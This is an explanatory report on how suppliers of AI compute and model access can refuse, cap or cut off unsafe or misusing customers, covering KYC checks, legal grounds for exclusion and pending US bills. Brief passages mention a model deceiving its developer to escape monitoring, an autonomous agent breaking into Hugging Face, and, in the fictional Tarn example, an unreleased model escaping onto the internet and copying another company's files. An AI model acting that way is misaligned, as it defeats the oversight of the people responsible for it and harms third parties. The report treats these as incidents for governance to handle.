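# Excluding unsafe actors from shared AI compute and model access

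## What exclusion means and who can impose it

Companies that rent out computing power or sell access to AI models choose whom they serve, and they occasionally cut off a customer. In September 2025 Microsoft stopped providing some services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry. The Guardian had reported on August 6 that the Israeli military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms forbid that use. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees that reviewers had searched Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements and emails, without opening any of the customer's files. These records supported parts of the story, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled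 the subscriptions concerned fifty days after the article but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. The recordings had probably gone by then, because the unit appears to have moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the first story, according to Guardian reporting quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*.

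Exclusion means refusing, suspending or ending a party's access to compute, a model or a platform. The supplier is whoever controls that access. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, usually measured in chips or total arithmetic operations. Many AI developers own few chips and rent compute in someone else's data center, which is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS).

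A supplier can use an exclusion list, which names parties or describes a class of parties to turn away, or an admission list, which names the only parties it will serve. With either list, it has to know who is asking for service. A know-your-customer (KYC) check establishes a customer's identity, its intentions and its beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls it. These checks produce false positives, which are parties that the supplier flags or shuts out although they broke no rule. An excluded party can appeal by arguing that the exclusion was wrong when the supplier made it. It can separately request re-admission on the grounds that it or the circumstances have changed, even if the exclusion was right.

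### The points of control

Several firms stand between a chip factory and a person typing a question, and each can refuse to serve the next in line. They differ a lot in what they can see and switch off.

The chip seller is the first party that could exclude an actor. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, knows its direct buyers but has traditionally known little about what happens to its chips after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that on November 30, 2026, the company said it would check customer sites after delivery and require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips a data center holds and where they are. Knowing where a chip is does not let Nvidia turn it off. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denies that its processors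 contain any remote off switch and argues against ever adding one, saying that hackers would find it too.

Nvidia can refuse future chip sales to a customer. It has indicated that it will not sell to customers who rent more than half of their AI processors to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report summarized in Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access*. This restriction is based on the renters' nationality, and the threat works only when the customer wants more chips.

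The pending Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track the location of advanced processors, but it would not give anyone the power to disable a diverted chip. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that by December 4, 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to put the act in the annual defense bill, which Congress had not yet passed. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, plans to introduce a bill next year that would require every advanced processor to verify a license before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

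Renting out chips gives the provider more control than selling them, because the customer never holds the hardware. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) compares the two for the US Commerce Department. When a chip is sold, the seller and its government control where it first goes, but they can't directly control resale, see what the chip computes or stop it. At best, they can punish violations they discover. A cloud company sells computing power for a limited time, so it can recheck the customer's identity, measure usage, lower the usage limit or stop the service at any point. For governments, this replaces a one-off decision about a shipment with continuing supervision. The Institute for Security and Technology expects this shift to make export control more operational and compliance-heavy (*A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026).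 The United States took that step in November 2026 with a licensing rule for some remote access.

A cloud company can cut off a customer, but it has limited information about what the customer is doing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what data center operators can learn without reading a customer's code or data. Billing and hardware records show who is paying, how much compute they use, and probably whether they are training a large model or running a finished one. The records do not show what data went into the training or whether the developer ran a particular safety evaluation. This gap matters a great deal if customers are to be excluded for poor safety practice. Contracts also restrict what providers can look at. For example, Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, promises not to access customers' content except to provide the service or comply with the law.

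The same distinction applies to what a cloud company can turn off. Heim and colleagues rated cutting off an account "highly feasible", and providers do it routinely. Blocking one particular model wherever it runs was not possible in 2024 unless the provider looked inside the customer's work. AWS may suspend a customer immediately upon notice if it reasonably determines there is a security risk or a material breach, and it may end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. Finding out what a customer is doing takes longer, and Microsoft spent its fifty days on that. Smith credited the Guardian with sources whose information Microsoft could not access because of its own privacy commitments.

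A model developer that sells access over the internet is better placed to observe conduct, because customers' requests through its application programming interface (API) and the answers they receive pass through machines it controls or rents. It can also close an account at once. FoloToy, a toymaker in Singapore, had built a talking teddy bear called Kumma on OpenAI's GPT-4o. On November 13, 2025, the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a US consumer organization, reported that the bear would discuss sexual fetishes and tell a child where to find dangerous objects. OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days. Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* carried OpenAI's statement that it monitors and enforces its rules for every developer using its API, but the suspension came after outsiders had tested the toy and published the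 results.

Model developers may know very little about a new customer. When PIRG tried signing up as a developer, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card, Futurism reported. Only Anthropic asked what the testers meant to build and whether it was for minors.

Platforms and resellers buy access and pass it on inside their own products. They know their end users, whom the supplier may never deal with, and can close individual accounts. AWS's terms require a customer that learns of a violation by one of its own users to suspend that user immediately. A platform can also lose access itself. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a popular coding tool that SpaceX had acquired. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed a shutoff date of November 12, eleven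 weeks away, and described this as the longest notice the contract provided. The exclusion did not extend to Cursor's users, who could still use supported OpenAI models inside Cursor with their own API keys, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026).

The last group is shared clusters run by governments, universities or non-profits. The operator of such a cluster controls the hardware, so it can monitor users and cut off their access in much the same way as a cloud company. Unlike a cloud company, public programs such as the US National AI Research Resource and the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking allocate computing time to projects that apply for it. Reviewers learn the purpose of the work before it starts, and they could also ask about safety practice then, when a refusal is least disruptive. The application process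 is in effect an admission list, but its force is limited because a large commercial developer can do without a public grant of computing time. Refusals would mostly affect academics and small firms.

### Four kinds of target

News reports tend to describe all of these events as a company "cutting off" another, which hides how different the reasons are.

Some targets of exclusion are users who misuse a service, such as the Israeli unit. Microsoft objected to what the unit did with ordinary storage and AI tools, not to how it builds AI.

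An unsafe developer is an organization that builds or runs AI without adequate safety practices, whether or not anyone misuses it. It may skip tests for dangerous capabilities, protect its models badly against theft, or ship a product with weak safeguards. The toy maker FoloToy is the closest documented case. Even in that case, OpenAI cited its ban on using its services to exploit, endanger or sexualize minors. It acted on harmful answers that anyone with the toy could reproduce, and judging whether a company's testing is good enough is much harder than reproducing such answers. FoloToy announced a safety audit, finished it in about a week and resumed sales. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reports that FoloToy's website soon offered OpenAI's newer models again, although neither company would confirm a reinstatement.

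Other customers lose access because of who owns them or where they come from. Nvidia limits renting to Chinese companies, and OpenAI said it was leaving Cursor because it could not be confident that the new owner, SpaceX, would respect its terms. OpenAI based this prediction on what it called a history of contract violations by Elon Musk's companies.

Suppliers also exclude competitors. In June 2025 Anthropic blocked the coding company Windsurf from its Claude models after news broke that OpenAI planned to buy it. Suppliers particularly worry about rivals using distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. But they can also exclude rivals purely for commercial advantage, and it is hard for outsiders to tell the motives apart. IDC interprets the Cursor withdrawal as a competitive move that strengthens Codex, OpenAI's own coding product. OpenAI gives distrust as the reason,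 and both explanations could be true.

It helps to sort disputed cases by what the excluded party would have to do to regain access. A customer excluded for misuse can stop the misuse, and a developer excluded for being unsafe can improve its testing. A customer excluded because its owner is distrusted needs a different owner, and a company excluded for being a competitor has nothing to correct.

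### Cloud companies as intermediaries for regulators

So far the supplier has been acting on its own judgment. Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that data center operators, which they call compute providers, should also act on behalf of regulators. Banks already do this when they verify identities and question suspicious transactions, as do airlines when they check passengers and refuse to board some of them. The scheme would cover only the few customers that use enough compute to build or run frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems.

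Compute providers would have four roles. One would be to protect models and data from theft, with physical guards as well as network defenses. Another would be to keep records of who used how much compute, so that investigators could trace responsibility after an incident. Most providers already keep such records for billing.

Verifying what customers report requires more of compute providers. If the law required developers to notify the government before any training run above a certain size, a customer might tell its provider that it was training several small models, each under the limit. The provider would compare this claim with the customer's actual compute use and flag any mismatch for the regulator to investigate. Providers would need common reporting standards, or a developer could split one large run among several of them and stay under the limit at each.

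Providers would enforce rules by denying or restricting compute. They could hold back a large training run until the developer proves it has notified the government, or refuse to serve a developer that lacks a required license. Milder measures include slowing the service or stopping a single workload. Heim and colleagues insist on separating enforcement from verification. A cut-off might rest on police intelligence that the provider could not have gathered, and a violation that the provider finds might lead to a fine rather than a cut-off.

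In this design, the regulator judges whether a developer is safe, and the cloud provider checks for the resulting license or notification. The provider rarely has to judge safety itself, which helps because billing records don't show a developer's safety practices. This works only where a regulator has defined adequate practice and issues something a provider can check. Where that hasn't happened, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers write safety conditions into their own terms of service, which leaves the provider to judge safety.

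The proposal offers a conceptual model and does not claim to be a finished policy. It is partly out of date because its case study was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those training very large models, initially models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also required developers to report to the government. The proposal's technical analysis does not depend on the order, but the provider's role as verifier largely does, since a provider cannot check compliance with a reporting duty that no longer exists.

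### Beyond a supplier's reach

Some of the most capable developers do not rent their compute from anyone. Heim and colleagues wanted the rules to cover in-house computing, so that a company could not escape them by describing its use as internal. A legal duty to keep records could work on such a company, but exclusion in the ordinary sense could not, because the company is its own supplier and would have to cut itself off. Cursor's deal with SpaceX shows how a customer can move into this position. The deal brought access to the Colossus clusters, with more than 700,000 AI processors coming online, according to Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*. OpenAI can still deny Cursor its models, but an outside cloud company would now achieve much less by refusing it compute. Nvidia could decline to sell the group more chips, but the ones already installed would keep running.

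Models with public weights are the other large gap. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can download and run a copy, so the developer has no account to close. A cloud company could refuse to host the model, but it would first have to recognize it among its customers' workloads. Heim and colleagues judged this kind of model-level control impossible without looking at code or data. Even a closed model may have a ready substitute. AFP reported that, after the suspension, FoloToy's website described Kumma as running on a chatbot from ByteDance's Coze platform.

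## Choosing the grounds for exclusion

A supplier that wants to turn away unsafe developers needs grounds it can apply to individual customers. Each ground should rest on something an outsider can check, such as a missing document or a dated event, and should give the developer a way to put things right. "Poor safety practices" is too vague because two careful reviewers could disagree about the same developer, and the developer would not know what to fix. Suppliers could draw five more usable grounds from existing laws and proposals: the lack of a license or required filing, a breach of the developer's own published safety framework, a failed or refused outside evaluation, a serious incident or its concealment, and a regulator's finding.

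### A missing license or filing

Failure to file a legally required disclosure is the easiest ground to check. The pending US *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as introduced in July, would make every "large frontier developer" file a yearly disclosure statement with a new Commerce Department official. A company without a current statement could not lawfully develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, which the bill defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The official would publish a list of the companies that had filed, so a cloud company could look up a customer in minutes.

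A customer missing from that list may be exempt or still have time to file. The duty covers only developers that, over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Newly covered companies get 90 days to file. A supplier cannot see a private company's accounts, so it could easily mistake an exempt customer for a delinquent one. To check, it would have to ask the customer for a signed declaration or ask the regulator.

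The filing also contains very little about safety. It lists names, addresses, owners and contact details, so a reckless developer with competent lawyers could meet the requirement. The penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day, or about $3.65 million a year, which is roughly 1% of what even the smallest covered developer spends on AI annually. A supplier's refusal to serve a developer would therefore do far more harm to its business than the fine.

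A license is more informative because somebody has judged the applicant before granting it, but the criteria vary. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress and smaller ones to get it from a new federal authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Chartered companies would also have to recognize unions and stay out of search and social media. A company might therefore lack a charter for reasons unrelated to dangerous models, and political opponents could use the congressional vote to deny a large company its charter. The proposal is a framework and not yet a bill.

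### Breach of the developer's own framework

A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Lawmakers in several places have chosen these documents as the basis for regulation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of a consensus around publishing and implementing them. California already fines large developers that fail to follow their own frameworks.

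A supplier that excludes developers for breaking their own commitments doesn't have to decide what good practice is, only whether a developer did what it promised. But the developer holds the evidence (test logs, internal messages, records of who approved a release). Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, an outside auditor would examine those records every year, report whether the developer had "substantially complied", and list any material deviations. Neither the auditor nor the developer could hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, so suppliers could read it.

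The weakness of this ground is that developers write the commitments they are judged against. A company can hardly break a promise to "consider appropriate mitigations", so this ground, used alone, would punish more forthcoming companies, which commit to specific tests at specific thresholds and can fail on a detail. The bill also provides for a regulator to set minimum contents, which would narrow that gap. The bill's other safeguard is weaker. A developer must publish a justification within 30 days of making a material change to its framework, but it could still drop an inconvenient commitment the week before breaking it.

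### A failed or refused evaluation

Evaluating whether a developer's rules and model are good enough comes closer to testing whether it is "unsafe" than auditing it against a framework, which only checks whether it followed its rules. The FRONTIER Act would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". This body would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions were adequate.

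Refusal is simple to prove if the request was clear and the evaluator acceptable, but failure can only be judged against a pass mark. The bill defines mitigation as adequate if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest evaluators could weigh those differently. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that a proposed testing requirement would bind only to the extent that the government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had the staff and tools to keep up with releases. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, quoted in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), says that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful.

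Evaluators may also lack independence. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that CAISI's evaluations are not free of industry influence, and notes that METR, a respected non-profit evaluator, receives computing credits from labs it works with. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would choose and hire its own verifier, so it could shop for a lenient one. To counter this, the bill would require the government to revoke a verifier's license if the models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had flagged the problem and the developer ignored it.

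Suppliers would have trouble even learning the result. The bill exempts verifiers' reports from freedom-of-information requests, and a cloud company's own records won't show the result either. Heim and colleagues suggest that confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data hidden while it is being processed, might eventually let a customer prove that it ran a given test without revealing its model. Until then, the supplier could require the customer by contract to share the verifier's conclusion.

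A cruder version of the test may be available soon. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety auditors, AP reports. The White House has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). From January a supplier could ask a frontier developer whether it has an outside auditor. A developer without one would have missed the White House deadline, but would not necessarily have broken a law.

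### A serious incident or its concealment

Incidents are less firm as evidence than they look, because legal definitions of an incident differ. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the privacy-law think tank FPF, compares the California and New York laws with an earlier federal draft and finds that the state definitions require actual harm, such as injury or property loss, while the draft did not. The state laws do cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which the draft left out. The FRONTIER Act as introduced covers that kind of deception, theft of a model's weights, and loss of control over a model, whether or not anyone is hurt.

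Another bill may define incidents too narrowly to cover the one that inspired it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems offered to third parties. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began during an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased model. A supplier that copied the bill's definition into its contract might have had no ground to act on the breach.

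The larger problem is that an incident doesn't reliably show that a developer is unsafe. A company with good monitoring will find more incidents than one that barely looks, and a company whose model weights were stolen is a victim as well as a risk. If every reported incident led to a cut-off, developers would report fewer. Concealment is therefore a much better ground for exclusion than the incident. The FRONTIER Act would give a developer 72 hours to report once it reasonably believes an incident has occurred, and 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk, so a violation would have a specific date. Proving the violation means showing when the developer knew about the incident, which usually takes internal messages or a whistleblower. A developer could also postpone the deadline by taking longer to conclude that an incident has occurred.

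### A regulator's finding

If exclusion depends on a formal finding, the supplier does not have to judge safety itself. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk must be of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination, would expire after 45 days. A final order would expire after 90 days and could be renewed only with a new finding.

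The regulator can demand evidence that no supplier could obtain, and it has to give reasons. But ordinary carelessness falls far below the threshold for an order, so a supplier that waited for one would keep serving nearly every unsafe developer. Officials may also use these powers for purposes other than safety, or appear to. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, for example, arose from a dispute over the military's use of the company's models. A supplier relying on an official finding should check whether the stated reason concerns safety practice.

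### What current law offers

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, require its provider (the developer that puts it on the market) to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A withdrawal would affect platforms that resell the model in Europe, but these powers do not allow the Commission to order a cloud company to stop renting chips to the developer.

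American states have favored disclosure rules. According to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new requirements, California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual compliance audits from 2028. California's law makes large developers publish frameworks and report critical incidents, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law provides no power to suspend a model and places no duty on the developer's suppliers. A supplier can still make a violation of these laws a breach of its own contract. Tam advises businesses to review their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting obligations.

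No federal statute yet uses poor safety practice as a trigger. Three main bills would change that, and they stood at different stages in early December 2026:

| Bill | Status | Main trigger | Reach to suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 23; revised outline November 19 | Missing filing, failed duties, imminent catastrophic risk | Possible, through emergency orders in the July text |
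| MONITOR Act | Announced December 3 | Release without approval | No published supplier duty identified |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Failure to meet government safety standards | No published supplier duty identified |

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act together, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan's November revision would keep the stronger state laws that the July text would have overridden, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Broadband Breakfast reported that Trahan had published a summary but no bill text by November 26.

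Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act (Targeted News Service) comes closest to using licensing as the ground for exclusion. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues describe as formalizing what the Trump administration already does. They rate the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, let the Commerce Department block a dangerous release and allow CAISI to require limits on how fast capabilities grow. According to the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would also impose civil penalties and set a minimum standard for state law. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately.

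One clause in the July FRONTIER text might extend emergency orders to suppliers. An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone else who, "with actual notice of the order, acts in concert or participation" with them in the suspended activity. A cloud company that knew of an order and kept running the forbidden training job would be taking a serious risk, since violations cost up to $10 million per day. It is less clear whether routine hosting counts as acting in concert, and the bill doesn't mention compute providers. It requires only final orders to be published, so a supplier might not hear of a provisional one unless somebody told it.

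Another clause, however, would make the emergency procedure the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That appears to rule out quiet government pressure on a cloud company to cut off a developer for that reason, though the company would remain free to act on its own judgment.

### The AI Diffusion Rule as a precedent

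The United States has once before written a rule that tied access to AI hardware to how well the recipient protected it. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, divided the world into groups of countries and limited how many advanced chips most of them could import. A data center operator could avoid much of the limit by becoming a "validated end user", which meant satisfying the Commerce Department on cybersecurity, physical security and staff vetting, and then reporting regularly. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

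The division of labor resembled the one Heim and colleagues had proposed, in which the government would inspect the guards and firewalls and the seller would only check the buyer's status. A regulator could attach safety conditions to compute in the same way.

Nobody knows how well the rule would have worked. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The conditions were also narrower than "safety" because they aimed to stop chips and weights from reaching adversaries. An operator with excellent security could have qualified without testing for dangerous capabilities. The rule also sorted many operators by nationality before it considered their security.

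### Open unless barred, or closed unless admitted

All five grounds can work with an exclusion list. An admission list instead requires applicants to show why they should get access, and the supplier needs no evidence against those it leaves out.

In April 2026, Anthropic used an admission list for its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged too good at hacking for general release. It offered the model to selected organizations for securing their own software, under a program called Project Glasswing. OpenAI likewise limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the government. California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* describes the June 2 executive order that had set up a voluntary version of this process. Developers would submit frontier models for review 30 days before full release, and for models with serious cyber capabilities,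 they would work with the government to choose "trusted partners" for early access.

The closed default makes sense when a single bad customer could do great damage and the restriction is short. It gives defenders time to fix software before attackers have the same tool. But its mistakes are harder to see than those of an exclusion list, because a small security firm that nobody thought to invite may never learn that anyone made a decision, while a company wrongly put on a list knows that something happened to it. The closed default also tends to let large, well-connected organizations in first.

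Neither program shows that admission lists can screen for safe developers. Glasswing chose organizations for how they would use the model, and an organization that is good at defending software may not be careful when it builds AI. Requiring every customer to be approved before renting compute would also be very disruptive. It would be more practical to require approval only for training runs above a high threshold, such as the 10^26 operations in the FRONTIER Act, and use an exclusion list for everyone else.

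### Matching the response to the fault

Whatever the ground for exclusion, the supplier can choose from four responses of increasing severity. It can warn the customer, identifying the fault and setting a deadline to fix it. It can cap the customer's compute, either by holding it at current usage or by blocking large training runs, while existing products keep working. It can suspend the service but preserve the account and data, or it can terminate the relationship. Caps deserve more attention than they get, because the concern about an unsafe developer is often its next model, and a cap can restrict work on that model without cutting off people who depend on the current one and have done nothing wrong.

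The FRONTIER Act's July text provides for fines, court orders to comply and emergency shutdowns, but gives the government little power to demand better precautions early. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, wants tools for closing gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Suppliers could provide some of these earlier measures through their contracts.

Tarn Systems, a fictional developer, rents all its compute from one cloud company. In this example, the July text is law and Tarn is large enough to be covered. Its yearly disclosure statement is 40 days overdue. During a security test, an unreleased model got onto the internet and copied files from another company's server. Tarn's engineers stopped it within an hour and reported it the next day. Nobody was hurt. Tarn promises in its published framework to run such tests without internet access.

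| Ground | What the cloud company can establish | Proportionate response |
|---|---|---|
| License or filing | Tarn's statement is 40 days late | Warning, with two weeks to file; then a cap |
| Own framework | A promised safeguard was missing or failed | Cap on new large training runs until an auditor reports |
| Outside evaluation | Tarn has neither failed nor refused one | No penalty; request an evaluation |
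| Incident or concealment | One incident, reported on time | Warning, and suspension of that test only |
| Regulator's finding | None | No action on this ground |

Cutting off every Tarn customer over late paperwork would be disproportionate. Read literally, the bill makes the missing statement the most serious item, because it forbids Tarn to operate any frontier model without one, but its penalty for the lapse would be $400,000. The framework ground justifies a stronger response, because the failed safeguard bears directly on whether the next test will be safe. It still doesn't justify a full suspension until somebody finds out whether Tarn skipped the safeguard or the model got around it.

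The facts support a warning and a temporary cap. If Tarn had hidden the break-in, the right response would be to suspend Tarn's frontier work while an outsider examined the logs. If Tarn had altered those logs, termination would be reasonable, because the cloud company could no longer trust the records it would need to decide when to lift a lesser measure.

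## Identifying customers and their workloads

In the Tarn example, the cloud company already knew who its customer was and that the customer trained frontier models. A real supplier has to find this out before it can look the customer up on a list of filings or know whose safety framework to read.

Know-your-customer checks come from banking. US law requires banks to identify their customers, examine risky ones more closely, keep monitoring accounts and report suspicious activity. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a version for companies that rent out compute. They wanted to close gaps in export controls on China and to warn the US government of risky AI development, so their scheme covers both nationality and safety.

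### The steps of a check

Only customers that use enough compute to build a frontier model would go through the full check. If Tarn applied as a new customer, the cloud company would ask for its legal name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and a list of its directors and senior managers, then compare the answers with government registries. This probably adds less work than it seems to, because orders of this size cost tens of millions of dollars and usually go through a sales team that already wants to know that the customer can pay.

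A registered company can be a shell for somebody else, so the cloud company also has to identify Tarn's beneficial owners. Egan and Heim borrow a test from US company-reporting rules, which covers anyone who owns or controls at least 25 percent of a company or otherwise exercises substantial control over it. For each owner, the cloud company records a name, date of birth, nationality, home address and government ID number. The 25 percent threshold is easy to apply, but investors can easily stay below it. If five investors held 20 percent each, the cloud company would have to work out for itself whether one of them had substantial control.

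Tarn then explains in general terms what it wants the compute for, and whether it will rent any of it to others. The cloud company can't easily verify this, but it can compare the statement with how the compute is later used. If Tarn said it would run a finished chatbot and the chips' activity starts to look like a training run, the company has reason to ask questions.

The compute threshold determines which customers need these checks. Egan and Heim measure it in total operations because cloud companies can calculate these from the chip-hours they bill. In 2023, Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached, and reviewing the figure regularly. Algorithms that achieve the same capability with less compute might justify lowering it. The supplier would set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. If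 the threshold were 10^26 operations, Tarn would trigger them at 5 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25. If Tarn reached the threshold without completing the check, it would lose access.

The running total includes failed experiments and trial runs as well as the final training run. Egan and Heim estimate that a whole project can use two to four times as much compute as the final run, so a customer could cross the threshold while building a model well below it. Crossing the threshold is therefore a reason to ask the customer questions, but it doesn't prove that the final run exceeded it.

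After approving a customer, the cloud company keeps watching for larger orders and for uses that don't match the stated purpose. It also records which customers with orders above the threshold it served or refused, and reports those that fit a "high-risk" profile set by the government. The proposed warning signs include being on a US sanctions or export-control list, strong ties to a country of concern, unexplained funding and a request for far more compute than leading models need. Nearly all of them are about nationality, ownership or money. Checks on safety practices are only a possible later addition. If the government made safe-development standards mandatory, cloud companies could ask customers to confirm that they follow them.

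Banking also shows how such a scheme can fail. US regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston, but more customers then evaded it by splitting large cash transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice known as structuring. An AI developer could similarly divide a project among several accounts.

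### The US rule proposed in 2024

The United States came fairly close to requiring identity checks for cloud customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule from the Commerce Department, was mainly meant to prevent misuse by foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move to new ones. It would have applied only to foreigners.

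The proposed rule was much broader than Egan and Heim's scheme because its identity checks had no compute threshold and would have covered almost any rented server, including free trials. Suppliers would have collected every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and internet addresses, but verified only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, using the same 25 percent test. They would first have had to tell foreigners from Americans, and the department asked commenters whether the required information was enough to do that.

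Each supplier could have chosen its own methods, provided they gave it "a reasonable belief" about who the customer was. It would have had to write down when it would refuse or close an account, what a customer could do while verification was pending, and how a legitimate customer who failed verification could get the mistake fixed. It would also have had to keep the records for two years after a customer closed or last used the account, and tell the department each year how often it had been unable to verify a foreign customer.

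The rule treated American resellers as suppliers with the same duties, but foreign resellers were harder to cover because the department has little direct power over them. The rule therefore required American suppliers to deal only with foreign resellers that ran equivalent checks, and to drop a reseller within 30 days of receiving evidence that it didn't. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, points out that suppliers would also have had to end a relationship if continuing it increased the risk of malicious use. The firm expected suppliers to have trouble turning such a loose standard into contract terms.

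The rule would also have required suppliers to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks, whatever the customer's intentions. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) describes reports that would include the planned computing power, the start and end dates, the customer's cybersecurity practices and any past breaches. After an investigation, the Commerce Secretary could have ordered suppliers to refuse a particular foreign person, or customers from an entire country.

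None of this took effect. Allison and Triolo expected final rules by the end of 2024, but the department does not appear to have issued any or formally withdrawn the proposal. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists it as proposed and not enacted. The AI reports depended on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked. The identity checks depended on an order he signed in January 2021, which a notice in the Federal Register (2026) still cited in March. The department could therefore probably revive the identity checks more easily than the AI reports.

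Export controls have brought back know-your-customer duties. A January rule on chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires recipients to screen remote users as a license condition, and the November 2026 licensing rule requires some ownership checks. Neither rule requires a check on whether a customer develops AI safely.

### Telling training from serving

An identity check shows who the customer is, but the supplier also needs some idea of what the customer is doing. Training a frontier model and serving a finished one to millions of users can both take huge numbers of chips. Heim and colleagues explain how a cloud company could tell the two apart without reading any code or data.

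A compute provider can start with the order, because a customer that wants tens of thousands of AI chips joined by a very fast network is much more likely than others to be planning a large training run. The bill also shows how long the customer had the chips, which limits the size of any run. If a customer rents 40,000 chips for 90 days, and each can perform 10^15 operations per second, they could perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations at full capacity. Real training uses only part of that capacity. At 34 percent, the share Heim and colleagues assume in one of their estimates, the total is about 1.06 × 10^26, just over the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The customer may have run hundreds of small jobs instead of training a frontier model, but the same calculation rules out nearly all other customers as having trained one.

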